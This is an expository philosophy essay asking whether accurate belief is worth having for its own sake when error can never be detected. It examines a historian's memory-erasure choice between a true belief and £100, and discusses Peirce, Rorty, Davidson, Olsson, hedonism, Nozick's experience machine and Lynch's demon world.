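# Valuing accurate belief for its own sake when accuracy cannot be detected

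## The question and the terms it uses

True beliefs are useful. For example, a traveller who is right about which road goes to Larissa will get there. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, asks whether a true belief is worth anything beyond its uses. This is hard to settle from ordinary cases, because mistakes tend to be discovered sooner or later and to have bad consequences when they are. So philosophers build cases in which the mistake cannot be discovered, because the true belief and the false one feel the same to hold, fit the same evidence and lead to the same later experience. They then ask whether it makes sense to prefer the true belief anyway.

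Suppose a historian has spent years on an unsigned letter and badly wants to know whether a minister or his secretary wrote it. She is about to have an operation that will erase her memory of a choice she makes beforehand. Under option T she wakes up believing the true answer, and under option F she wakes up equally confident of the false answer and £100 richer. The money arrives among other payments, so she will never trace it, and nothing else she later encounters will show which option she took. To exclude other motives, suppose also that she would like both answers equally well, and that she has retired and will publish nothing more, so she misleads no reader. When she chooses, she does not know who wrote the letter, only that T will leave her with the right name. If she takes T, she gives up £100 to have a true belief and gets nothing else that she will ever notice.

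The philosopher Chase Wrenn describes a similar case in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*. Someone must choose between two oracles who speak on unimportant matters. Oracle A is right 60% of the time, but gives no reasons and sounds implausible. Oracle B is right 59.9% of the time and gives persuasive arguments. The chooser then forgets the oracles and the choice, and keeps only the beliefs. Wrenn's chooser weighs truth against justification (the support that reasons give a belief), while the historian has to weigh it against money. In both cases, forgetting prevents the person from looking back on the choice with pride or regret, so the historian can feel any satisfaction with it only in the minutes before the anaesthetic.

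### Belief, credence and accuracy

Two common ways to describe what a person thinks about a question are outright belief and credence. An outright belief is what people report when they say "I think I switched off the gas". A credence is a degree of confidence, given as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" is reporting a credence of 0.7. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011).

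An outright belief is true or false. A credence of 0.7 is neither, but it can be nearer to the truth or further from it, and accuracy is this nearness. The usual reference point, which a supplement to the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, sets out formally, is the credence an omniscient being would have: 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Suppose the historian wakes up 90% sure of her answer. Under T her credence in the true answer is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the omniscient figure. Under F she gives 0.9 to the false answer and so only 0.1 to the true one, a gap of 0.9. She feels 90% sure either way. Introspection gives her the number, but the accuracy of the number also depends on who held the pen. (Formulas called scoring rules turn such gaps into grades, and they differ over how heavily to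 penalise a bad miss.)

Each of the historian's two possible beliefs is also empirically adequate, meaning it never leads to a false prediction about experience, whether or not it is true. In most of life empirical adequacy is the best test of truth anyone has, but in this case a false belief would pass it too.

Knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can be true without the guesser knowing it. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Some say good reasons, some a reliable source, and some the absence of luck. Since Plato's dialogue *Meno*, they have also asked why this extra requirement should matter, given that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. Plato's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, is that knowledge is tied down, so a traveller who knows the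 way keeps going when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction, while one with only a true belief may lose confidence and turn back.

That advantage doesn't help the historian, since no later experience will ever test her belief. It is arguable whether she would know the answer under T. The procedure reliably delivers the truth, which is enough for knowledge on some theories, but she has no better reasons than she would have had under F, which on other theories counts against her knowing. Either way, the obvious loss under F is that she is wrong. *Getting it Right* also allows for the view that knowing has value of its own because true belief is part of it. The puzzle is therefore mostly about truth, and only secondarily about knowledge.

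### Final and instrumental value

A thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, but he would fight to keep it from her if he came to expect it to kill her. He needs no further reason to want her to live. One can tell the two kinds of value apart by repeatedly asking why something is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), the answers have to stop at something that "just is" good. The entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates, which includes truth and true opinions as well as pleasure, friendship and beauty.

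Many writers call this kind of value "intrinsic", but the word is awkward for truth. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) reserve "intrinsic" for value that rests on a thing's internal properties, and argue that people can also value a thing for its own sake because of its relations to other things. For example, an admirer of Princess Diana may value a dress because it was hers, without wanting it for any further purpose. The truth of a belief is also a relation. The historian is right because of something a minister or a secretary did long before she was born, and that event is not part of her belief. So if being right is good for its own sake, "final" is the safer word. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, separates three accounts of final value (non-instrumental value, value as an end, and value that does not derive from other value) and thinks that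 none of them gives value theory a better basic concept than the old notion of intrinsic value. The historian's £100 lacks final value on all three accounts, because it is good only for what it buys.

Truth can have final value without outweighing every other good. Wrenn points out that a man's last days may go better if he does not know that they are his last, and that this is no objection to the final value of truth, because a thing can be good for its own sake and still be outweighed. A historian who takes F may still value being right, but at less than £100. Nor does caring who wrote one letter commit her to the much stronger claim, which *The Good and the True* examines, that believing truly is valuable as such, whatever the belief is about. On that claim, even a true belief about the number of grains of sand on a beach would have some value.

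Philosophers also speak of epistemic value, a narrower kind that something has from the standpoint of inquiry alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines veritism as the view that only true belief, or accuracy where belief comes in degrees, has final epistemic value. A veritist need not have a view about the £100. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares the pursuit of truth with coffee production, which aims at great-tasting coffee, although nobody concludes from this that great-tasting coffee is good for its own sake.

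Whether someone values a thing is a separate question from whether it is valuable. Wrenn argues that truth has almost no intrinsic value, and probably none, but he does not conclude that people should stop caring about it for its own sake. The historian's question is primarily about caring, namely whether her preference for T makes sense. A theory of what is really valuable is relevant to the answer but does not settle it.

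Decision theory describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers assigned to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome is a description of how things turn out, and it may include facts that the agent never learns, such as who wrote the letter.

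### Three senses of "coherent"

People who doubt the historian's preference often say that it is incoherent, and they can mean quite different things by this.

They may mean that it is unintelligible. Someone who says she wants Tuesday to be heavier than Wednesday has not yet expressed a preference, even an odd one. A critic who thinks that a claim has meaning only if it bears on somebody's experience will make this objection to at least some versions of the historian's case, because on that view "the true answer" refers to nothing that the historian could prefer.

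They may mean that it is inconsistent with the rest of what she thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates inconsistent beliefs with a person who thinks that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four. Each belief is intelligible, but they cannot both be true. Preferences can clash in a similar way. If the historian prefers T to F, F to cancelling the operation, and cancelling it to T, then whichever she picks, she would have preferred another option.

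Or they may mean that it is not reasonable. A man who gives up his marriage to count the blades of grass in his garden has an intelligible aim and may pursue it consistently, but few people would call him reasonable. A preference can be reasonable in the weaker sense that a reasonable person may have it, or in the stronger sense that she ought to have it. Wrenn imagines one person who would put up with three seconds of mild discomfort to learn a pointless truth and another who would put up with three minutes, and he finds no grounds for telling either that they are wrong. He thinks that people may value truth but need not value it to any particular degree.

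Showing that a utility function could represent the historian's preference for T helps defend her as consistent, but does little to show that £100 is a sensible price.

### Four grades of undetectability

"She could never tell the difference" is also less precise than it sounds, because it doesn't specify who could never tell, or when. An objection that is strong against one version of the case may not apply to another. The versions fall into four grades.

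1. **The agent can tell the options apart when she chooses, but not afterwards.** This is the historian's own position. She knows which option is T, picks one, and forgets. Her ignorance begins only after the decision, so there is a moment at which she can act on her preference with her eyes open.

2. **The agent never can, but other people can.** Suppose a collector owns what she takes to be Diana's dress. An exact replica would look the same to her for the rest of her life, while a ledger at the auction house records which of the two she has. The historian would be in the same position if the surgeon picked the option for her and told her colleagues but not her.

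3. **Nobody ever can, though what the agent does changes her chance of being right.** Say that a fire has destroyed every paper that could identify the letter's author. The historian can still choose between two methods of comparing handwriting, one of which has done better on letters of known authorship. The better method gives her a better chance of a true belief about this letter too, and no one will ever find out whether it worked here. Wrenn's oracles fit this grade if nobody checks their pronouncements: choosing Oracle A over Oracle B buys a tenth of a percentage point.

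4. **Nobody ever can, and nothing the agent does changes her chance.** Descartes imagined an evil genius who deceives a person about the whole external world. The trouble, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that a person's reasons for her beliefs could be exactly what they are now while her surroundings, or history itself, were quite unlike what she takes them to be. *this territory does not exist*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, brings up another example, a world that exists but has no causal connection with ours. No instrument reaches such a world, and no method of forming beliefs about it has a track record. A person may still wish to be right about it, but the wish gives her nothing to do.

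Philosophers have taken three main positions on cases like these. The first is that a person can sensibly value only differences that someone could discern, and *this territory does not exist* defends a strong claim related to this one, that beliefs that do not constrain what one expects to experience are, with some caveats, meaningless. The second is that truth matters even when error would never show. Its supporters often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experience she likes while she floats in a tank believing it real. The third is that people in these cases value something that usually comes with truth, such as good reasons or the satisfaction of having an answer, rather than truth itself.

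## The view that only discernible differences can be valued

A critic who thinks the historian should take the £100 can argue in two ways. She can deny that a person could aim at truth over and above an answer they feel sure of. Or she can accept that the historian wants the truth but deny that having it would do the historian any good, because it would never affect the historian's experience. The first argument comes from the pragmatists, philosophers who explain ideas by their bearing on practice. The second comes from hedonists and others who think how well a life goes depends only on how it feels.

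### Peirce on where inquiry stops

The pragmatist argument begins with Charles Sanders Peirce's essay *The Fixation of Belief*, published in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1877. Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they have no wish to change. He adds that belief disposes people to act. The Assassins, he says, rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness, and they would not have done so if they had doubted it. Doubt produces no such habit and only makes people struggle to get rid of it, a struggle Peirce calls inquiry. Since inquiry starts with doubt and stops when doubt stops, he concludes that its sole object is "the settlement of opinion".

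Most people would say that they want a true opinion, as Peirce expects. He replies that if they test this idea, they will find that they are entirely satisfied as soon as they reach a firm belief, whether it is true or false. He also argues that a person cannot aim at anything outside her knowledge, because what does not affect the mind cannot motivate mental effort. If people then say that they want a belief they will think true, he answers that they think all their beliefs are true, so the qualification adds nothing. He repeated these arguments almost word for word in an 1893 revision, also titled *The Fixation of Belief*.

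One of Peirce's examples is close to the historian's case. Suppose that death is annihilation, and that a man believes he will go straight to heaven if he carries out a few simple observances. The belief gives him an easy pleasure and will never disappoint him. Peirce does not see what anyone can say against a man who spends his life avoiding whatever might change his mind, provided that he succeeds. But Peirce expects him to fail in practice. He will meet people who think differently, it will occur to him that their opinions may be as good as his own, and he will lose confidence. Peirce's complaint against the stubborn man is therefore that comfortable error tends not to last, which doesn't apply to the historian because her error under F would last.

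Peirce's test is weaker than it looks, though, because "satisfied" can describe either a person or what the person wanted. A man who seems to remember locking his front door may fall asleep satisfied, but he wanted the door to be locked, and if his memory is wrong, that desire is unsatisfied. Philosophers who call a preference satisfied usually mean that what the person preferred is in fact the case, whether or not the person ever finds out. Peirce is right that people stop inquiring once they feel sure. But someone who wanted the truth would also stop then, because she would think she had it, so her stopping doesn't show whether she wanted the truth or only to feel sure.

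His point about motives has a similar gap. The philosopher Erik Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, answers that facts affect minds all the time. For example, a tree outside the window causes him to believe that there is a tree there. This answer works for trees but less well for the letter whose supporting papers have all burned, since who wrote it may no longer affect anybody's opinion. A better answer is that the thought of a thing is enough to move a person to seek it.

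Prospectors who dug in hills that held no gold still wanted gold, even though no gold affected their minds. Before her operation, the historian can likewise think about being right, and she knows which option will make her right.

Peirce himself does not keep to his conclusion that any firm belief leaves people entirely satisfied. Later in the essay he compares four ways of settling opinion: clinging to what one already thinks, obeying an authority, following what seems agreeable to reason, and science. He grants that the first three have their comforts, but says that the reader, after all, "wishes his opinions to coincide with the fact", and that only science can bring this about. Olsson suggests that Peirce needed only the more modest premise that people who agree on nothing else about method can agree that they want beliefs that last. Peirce's later summary of the essay, which opens the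 chapter *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method for the Fixation of Belief* (2006), also suggests a milder reading. He says there that the essay shows how the conception of truth gradually develops, under the action of experience, out of the settlement of belief. If so, people come to want truth because wilful belief keeps failing them, and they may go on wanting it even where such failure is impossible.

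### Davidson and Rorty on truth as a target

Donald Davidson, in *Truth Rehabilitated* (2000), objects to calling truth a goal because people can neither see it as a target nor recognise it when they reach it. He thinks people know many things but never know for certain which of their beliefs are true. They can collect more evidence or check their calculations, which is often worthwhile because it raises their confidence. He sees nothing beyond this that could be called pursuing truth. Davidson still places truth among the most elementary concepts people have, in a passage quoted by Huw Price (2026) in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*.

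Davidson's objection demands both that a goal be visible beforehand and that it be recognisable afterwards. Wrenn, who devised the two oracles, rejects the second demand in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005), in answer to a similar complaint from Richard Rorty. An engineer who wants to design the most efficient refrigerator possible may never be able to know that she has done it, but the goal keeps her trying new ideas. A soldier who wants to die for his country will not be alive to learn that he has succeeded. Wrenn says that being unable to recognise a goal means only that a person might keep aiming at it after reaching it. And if recognising a goal required infallible certainty, no goal would be recognisable, not even getting to Larissa.

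The demand for visibility fits ordinary research better than it fits the historian's case. A researcher comparing theories has nothing that marks the true one, but the historian knows which option leads to the correct name.

Rorty's argument is more elaborate. He states its first two premises at the opening of his essay, Rorty (1998), in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, and Wrenn reconstructs the rest from his writings:

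1. If something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy.
2. When a person has a specific doubt about whether one of her beliefs is true, she can resolve it only by asking whether the belief is adequately justified. For someone deciding what to believe now, assessing truth and assessing justification are the same activity.
3. There is no property of truth for her to aim at beyond this. To call "snow is white" true is only to say that snow is white.
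4. There is such a thing as justification, and a belief has it when it meets the standards of some audience.
5. So inquiry aims at justification, and truth is not a further goal.

Philosophers call the third premise minimalism about truth. On this view, the word "true" is mainly a convenience. In Wrenn's example, it lets a speaker endorse everything Grandma said about saving money without repeating it.

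Rorty also sets aside doubts too abstract for anyone to act on, such as Descartes's, and calls them "make-believe", a phrase he credits to Peirce. This standard would exclude the evil genius but not the historian's case, because she can improve her chance of being right.

In a published debate with the French philosopher Pascal Engel, which Olsson reviews, Rorty readily admits that "true" and "justified" are different concepts. Engel asks him to imagine that a whole community has been brainwashed, and says we would surely call its members' beliefs justified but false. Rorty can accept this wording because he interprets it differently. For him, to say that a belief is justified but perhaps not true is to warn that some better-informed or more imaginative audience might reject it.

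That reading becomes awkward once the evidence is gone. After the fire, no better-informed audience will ever examine the letter, yet the historian can sensibly say that her view of it may be false. Rorty might answer that one can always imagine a better audience, such as someone who stood beside the desk and saw who held the pen. But an imagined witness could also discern the difference between T and F, so if imagined witnesses count, the historian's preference passes the test that was supposed to rule it out.

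### Whether one practice can serve two aims

Rorty illustrates his conclusion with an archer in the ancient world who thinks she is trying both to hit the bull's-eye and to please the goddess Diana. She has two goals in the trivial sense that she believes she does. But Diana does not exist, so according to Rorty the archer is, in any serious sense, only trying to hit the bull's-eye. He thinks inquirers who say they want truth as well as justification are making the same mistake.

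Wrenn supposes instead that Diana does exist, and that mortals can please her only by hitting bull's-eyes. The archer practises exactly as before, since there is no other way to please the goddess, but she now has two aims, to hit the target and to please Diana. An observer could not tell from her shooting whether she cared about Diana. So Rorty can't infer a single aim from a single practice alone. He needs a further premise, which has to come from minimalism, that nothing corresponds to Diana in the case of truth.

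It is doubtful that minimalism can do this. Wrenn accepts it for the sake of argument and says that a person aims at truth when she tries to believe a thing if and only if it is so. The historian can express her preference this way: she wants to believe that the minister wrote the letter if the minister did, and that the secretary wrote it if the secretary did. She can say this without using the word "true" or mentioning any mysterious property that beliefs might have. Her preference depends on ordinary people and things, and minimalists do not deny that these exist.

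Wrenn also attacks the second premise, that judging a belief true and judging it justified are one activity. He uses an example from the television cartoon *The Simpsons*, in which Homer believes that the police have arrested his son Bart. To judge whether this belief is justified, Homer's wife Marge has to investigate why Homer holds it and whether he has ignored evidence. She need not reach any opinion about Bart. To judge whether the belief is true, she has to investigate Bart. If she calls it true, she commits herself to agreeing with Homer, though she may still think his reasons are terrible, since he might have hallucinated the whole thing.

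Rorty would say that this changes nothing for Homer, who has only his own evidence to go on. Wrenn replies that there is still a difference from the first-person point of view, provided that justification means meeting a community's standards. Someone who wants only to meet the standards can stop once she has applied them, while someone who wants to be right also has to ask whether the standards are any good, for example whether beliefs that met them in the past held up later. Rorty could reply that he means the best standards, the ones that "educated, sophisticated, tolerant, wet liberals" would accept on reflection. Wrenn concedes there may then be no difference in practice. But he thinks good standards are ones that a belief tends to meet only if it is true, so nobody can care about meeting good standards while being indifferent to truth. A physicist who did not care whether protons are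 larger than electrons would have no reason to care whether her belief about them would survive scrutiny.

Price has argued since the 1980s that truth makes a practical difference of another kind, and he returns to the dispute in his 2026 essay. He imagines a community, the Mo'ans, whose members voice their opinions sincerely but have no norm of truth. When one says that it will rain and another says that it won't, neither treats the other as mistaken, as if each had only reported their own opinion. According to Price, they lack the sense that a disagreement means somebody is at fault and needs to be resolved. Rorty objected that there could be no such people, because noises that nobody ever tries to correct would not count as assertions. Price takes this as a concession, because if removing the norm of truth would leave no assertions at all, then the norm makes an enormous difference to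 practice.

Price's argument seems right as a reply to Rorty, but it helps the historian only a little. Price describes what truth does for people who talk to one another, but the historian has retired and will mislead no one. A community's need to treat error as a fault does not show that a private and permanent error is bad in itself. His argument does show that her wish to avoid error is an ordinary one, though in her case it no longer serves its usual purpose.

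### Goals that nobody can check

Olsson thinks that Peirce and Rorty go wrong about goals in general, and he draws on management science to show it. Organisations set goals in order to achieve them. In the theory he borrows from Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson, a goal G is "achievement-inducing" for a person S if setting it raises her chance of reaching it:

P(S attains G | S sets herself G) > P(S attains G).

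This would rule out goals that nobody fully attains, such as world peace, so the theory also counts coming closer to the goal. A goal is rational if it does this job well enough. It helps if people can see from the goal which direction to go in, can check their progress, and are motivated to try. These advantages can conflict. For example, a team may play better if told to thrash every opponent than if given a precise table of winning margins.

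Olsson then states "Peirce's Principle", an assumption that he finds in Peirce. The principle is that when one goal demands strictly more than another, and a person who has reached one of them cannot tell which, the less demanding goal is the more rational one. True belief demands more than belief, and a person cannot tell the two apart from the inside, so the principle favours aiming at belief.

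Olsson's counterexample to Peirce's Principle is a meter that shows whether a dangerous pollutant has passed a safe limit. It is the only such meter, and it sometimes misfires. Someone could aim to use the meter and correctly determine whether the air is safe, or aim only to use the meter. After taking a reading, she cannot tell whether she has achieved both goals or only the second, so Peirce's Principle implies that she should settle for the second. Olsson finds this implausible, because wanting to get the answer right will inspire more effort. He makes the same reply to Rorty, who in his view relies on a related principle that favours whichever goal gives clearer directions. Justification gives clearer directions than truth, but truth may motivate people more, and they can keep both, with truth as the distant goal and justification as the working one. For example, a university may judge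 its research by citations and still do better if its staff are trying to produce good research.

Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology, objected that strong motivation is dangerous when nobody can check the result. People who are inspired by truth may convince themselves that they have it and defend it almost regardless of the consequences. His examples are religion and scientists who will not give up an old theory. Olsson replies that Thomas Kuhn, whom Kroes cites, thought scientists need a stubborn commitment to shared theories to make any progress, but this does not address the religious cases.

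Olsson's evidence is also mixed. He reports studies in which specific goals produced more effort than vague ones, and he notes that people often try harder when they can see how they are doing. Neither finding obviously favours truth as a goal, since "find the truth" is a vague instruction and success is hard to check. He also claims that many people will go to almost any length for the truth, while few would do as much merely to settle an opinion. This is plausible, but he offers it as an observation, without figures.

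Even if Olsson is right, he defends truth as a goal because it is useful. People who adopt it work harder and choose better methods, such as gathering evidence they might otherwise have ignored. Working harder would not help the historian, since T gives her the right name however little effort she makes. Olsson removes one reason for thinking that she could not have truth as a goal, but he doesn't give her a reason to pay for it.

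### The experience requirement

The other argument against paying relies on the experience requirement, the claim that a thing can make a person's life better or worse only by affecting that person's experience. This argument does not depend on any view about aims. James Griffin named the requirement in *Well-Being* (1986), although he rejected it. Hedonists accept it because they think that only pleasures make a life good for the person living it, and only pains make it bad. Other mental-state theorists also count other experiences, such as absorption in a task. Both groups agree that if two lives feel exactly alike, neither is better for the person who lives it. On this view the historian does better under F, by however much £100 improves her experience.

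The experience requirement is attractive partly because it keeps remote events from counting as benefits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and wanting her to be cured. They never meet again, and when she is cured years later, he does not hear of it. His wish has come true, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone any better. The experience requirement explains why, since the cure made no difference to his experience. Another explanation is that his wish was about her life, not his. The historian's wish is about the state of her own mind, so someone who prefers the second explanation can still hold that T would benefit her.

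Shelly Kagan offers a more general reason in *Me and My Life* (1994). He suggests that whatever benefits a person must make a difference in that person, and that a person is a body and a mind. When a belief is true because of what somebody wrote long ago, its truth makes no difference in the believer. Even if this is correct, it does not fully establish the experience requirement, because bodily changes that a person never feels could still count. And someone who thinks that being right is good for people will reject the premise that a benefit must make a difference in the person.

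In *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021), Willem van der Deijl starts from the common view that all and only sentient beings can have good or bad lives. A stone cannot be badly off, and the obvious reason is that it feels nothing. He argues that if the capacity for experience makes a being's welfare possible, it would be odd for that welfare to depend on things outside its experience. The argument explains well why stones are excluded, but it is less clear that it settles what is good or bad for sentient beings. Sentience could be required for welfare without determining what welfare consists of, just as players must register to win a chess tournament but registration does not decide who wins.

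Most resistance to the requirement comes from imagined cases, most famously Nozick's experience machine. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp defends hedonism and gives reasons not to trust people's reactions to such cases. He suggests that people may value accomplishment because of their distant ancestors' unreflective commitments, and not because of any insight into what makes a life good. One can easily extend this suggestion to truth. Mistakes had consequences in nearly every situation humans have faced, so people who disliked being wrong would have done well even if error in itself did them no harm. Their descendants might then feel the same dislike even in an imagined case where error has no consequences.

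An explanation like this should reduce confidence in a bare intuition about the historian, but it does not show that the intuition is false. Critics of hedonism can point out that evolution also explains why people value pleasure so highly. Hedonists usually reply that they do not need to rely on an inherited opinion that pain is bad, because anyone in pain can feel that it is. The value of true belief has no comparable support, because being right has no feeling of its own.

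### What benefits a person and what she can want

The experience requirement implies that T does the historian no good, but it does not imply that she cannot want T. The requirement concerns what makes a life better for the person living it, and people want many things that do nothing for their own lives. Someone who sends money anonymously to a flooded town wants the people there to eat, and she would be horrified by an offer of the belief that they are eating in place of the food. Many hedonists are utilitarians, who think that people should promote everyone's happiness, including that of people they will never hear of. They could hardly recommend this if a person could want only her own experiences.

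In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian and a hedonist about what is good, describes a man who would rather grasp the truth than half-rely on generally accepted fictions, although he expects the truth to be more painful and expects no later effect on his consciousness either way. Sidgwick says that this man prefers a relation between his mind and something independent of it, because if he later learned that he had been wrong about what was true, he would think his preference had been mistaken. A preference between two feelings could not turn out to be mistaken in that way. Sidgwick then asks whether such a relation is worth having for its own sake. He answers that, on calm reflection, people can justify the importance they give to it only by its contribution to the happiness of sentient beings.

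A critic needs another premise to get from the experience requirement to a limit on what people can want. She might claim that everyone in fact acts only for the sake of their own pleasure. In *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce gives this doctrine as an example of a theory that people accept because it seems agreeable to reason, and says it "rests on no fact in the world". The generous donor is evidence against it, unless the critic insists that the donor must secretly be after a warm feeling, and then it is hard to say what could count as evidence against the doctrine.

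Or the critic might claim that it is unreasonable to want what does you no good. That would condemn the donor too, so the critic will probably require only that a reasonable preference be for something that is good for somebody. This is harder for the historian to answer. The donor's sacrifice made other people better off, but if the experience requirement is true, the historian's preference benefits nobody, because her own life is no better under T and her choice makes no difference to anyone else's. Her preference would still be intelligible, and it could be consistent with everything else she wants. To defend it as reasonable, she would have to deny either the experience requirement or the critic's wider claim.

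## The view that truth matters even when error would never show

Critics of the experience requirement usually describe a life that feels wonderful but rests on error, and ask whether anyone would want it. If people reject such a life, they seem to care about something besides experience. Showing that they care about having true beliefs takes further argument, and showing that true belief has final value takes still more.

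### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974) introduced the experience machine in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and comes out briefly to make each new choice. Nobody outside needs her, because everyone else can plug in too. Nozick thinks people would still refuse to plug in, and concludes that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

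Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, such as write a novel, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick calls her "an indeterminate blob". Finally, they want to stay open to contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. Nozick doesn't mention true belief in any of these reasons, though the last comes close.

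Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result she would have produced. A user of the result machine could be right about a lot. If she seems to be curing a disease, the disease really disappears, and she is mistaken only about who cured it. Nozick still finds these machines disturbing, because they live people's lives for them. He suggests that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

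Nozick returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989) and changed the machine in ways that matter for undetectable error. The user of the 1974 machine comes out every two years and learns where she has been. In the later version she can enter for the rest of her life and will not remember having entered, which puts her in the historian's position. Nozick asks whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, as it would be if only feelings mattered, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

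The 1989 discussion also includes an example without a machine. Parents imagine a happy future for their child, who will take pride in his art, his marriage and his own children. But the critics who praise his work are pretending and laugh at him behind his back, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. He will never find out. Few parents would call it a wonderful life. Nozick says that such a person enjoys the thought that he is loved and admired because he thinks it is true, and he wants it to be true. He also wants more than the feeling of being connected to reality, which the machine could give him.

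People disagree about what this proves. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the original passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers apparently find different arguments in it. On a modest reading, Nozick is describing what people care about, while on a more ambitious one he is saying that a life in the machine is worse whatever people care about. In 1974 he writes mostly about what "matters to us", which fits the modest reading. In 1989 he clearly wants the ambitious one, since he says that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

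### What the machine leaves mixed in

The machine is a good test of whether people care only about their feelings, which is the question Nozick designed it for. It is a much worse test of whether they care about truth. Someone who plugs in loses her friends and her work, and according to Nozick her character and her free choices too, at the same moment as she acquires a great many false beliefs. Her refusal doesn't show which of these losses she minds. (Experimenters have since found that not everyone refuses, and that the answers depend heavily on how they describe the choice.)

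One way to separate false belief from the other losses is to imagine a machine whose user knows all along that she is in a tank and that the friend across the table is a simulation, but enjoys herself anyway. She has no false beliefs about her situation, but she still writes no novel and has no friends. Many people who would refuse Nozick's machine would presumably also refuse to spend their lives in this one, and false belief can't be their reason for refusing it.

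The deceived artist is a better case, because he does real work and lives among real people. But he wants his wife to be faithful as well as wanting to be right about whether she is, and his deception involves the failure of both desires. If a friend told him about her affairs, his belief about her would become accurate, but he would still lack a faithful wife. The historian wants only to be right about who wrote the letter. She would be equally happy for it to have been the minister or the secretary, so the only thing wrong with F, from her point of view, is that she would be mistaken.

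One can therefore accept everything Nozick says about novels and marriages and remain unmoved by the letter. But his examples give her some support, because if people can want real friends and achievements, and not just experiences of them, it would be strange if they could not also want real accuracy. Nozick says that people want their beliefs, "or certain of them", to be true.

Nozick also says that the valuable thing is connection to reality, not just true belief. This connection includes knowledge, which on his theory involves tracking the facts. Roughly, a person tracks a fact if she believes it and would not have believed it had it been false. T gives the historian something like this, since if the secretary had written the letter, T would have left her with the secretary's name. F is just as sensitive to who wrote the letter, but it always gives her the wrong name. So the sort of connection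 Nozick has in mind requires a belief to be right as well as sensitive to the facts.

### Lynch's demon world

The philosopher Michael Lynch directs his argument at belief itself. Whiting, in *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*, discusses the version Lynch gave in his 2004 paper *Minimalism and the Value of Truth*. Lynch asks his readers to choose between living in the actual world and living in a world that Descartes's evil demon has made for them. In the demon's world their beliefs are false but would serve them exactly as well. He thinks they would choose the actual world, because they find the prospect of being undetectably wrong disturbing. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

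1. Beliefs in the demon's world would be as useful as beliefs in the actual world.
2. People would choose the actual world anyway.
3. So people prefer true beliefs for some reason other than their usefulness.
4. So true belief has final value.

Step 3 follows only if the two worlds differ in nothing people care about except whether their beliefs are true. In Descartes's story the whole external world may be an illusion, so a mother who chooses the actual world may simply want her children to exist. A smaller deception would avoid this problem. The demon might leave the world alone and change only one belief, about who wrote a letter. Anyone who still objected would be objecting to the error, but far fewer people would be disturbed. Much of the force of Lynch's example comes from the scale of the deception, which also causes people to lose things other than true beliefs.

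Step 4 is harder to reach. Whiting calls this strategy "Millian", after John Stuart Mill, who wrote that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. Whiting is prepared to allow the strategy for the sake of argument. Wrenn thinks it gives weak support in this case, because people would probably care about truth for its own sake even if it had no value of its own. That is plausible, whether the cause is evolution or mere habit, as when a miser comes to love money. The point can be put in terms of probability. How strongly a preference supports a claim about value depends on this ratio:

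P(people prefer truth | truth has final value) / P(people prefer truth | truth has no final value).

If Wrenn is right, the two probabilities are close, the ratio is near 1, and the preference tells us little about value either way.

Lynch also wants to conclude that, all else equal, believing any given proposition is good when the proposition is true and not good when it is false. Matthew McGrath, in *Lynch on the Value of Truth*, a discussion of Lynch's book *True to Life* (2004), doubts that this follows from the value of truth in general. He grants that it might be wonderful to believe the truth about every question one considers, but doubts that this makes each true belief good for someone who is often wrong. This gap matters to the historian because she needs truth to be valuable even in a single belief about a single letter.

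Lynch calls true belief a cognitive good, in the way that clear writing is an aesthetic good and tasty food a culinary one. In *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (2013), auf der Straße objects that this leaves unclear for whom true belief is good, and in what respect. If Lynch means that people praise each other for believing truly, auf der Straße finds that implausible, because many people often do not care whether others are right. The comparison with food is also not enough for the historian, because knowing that a dish is good as food does not tell her what she should give up to have it.

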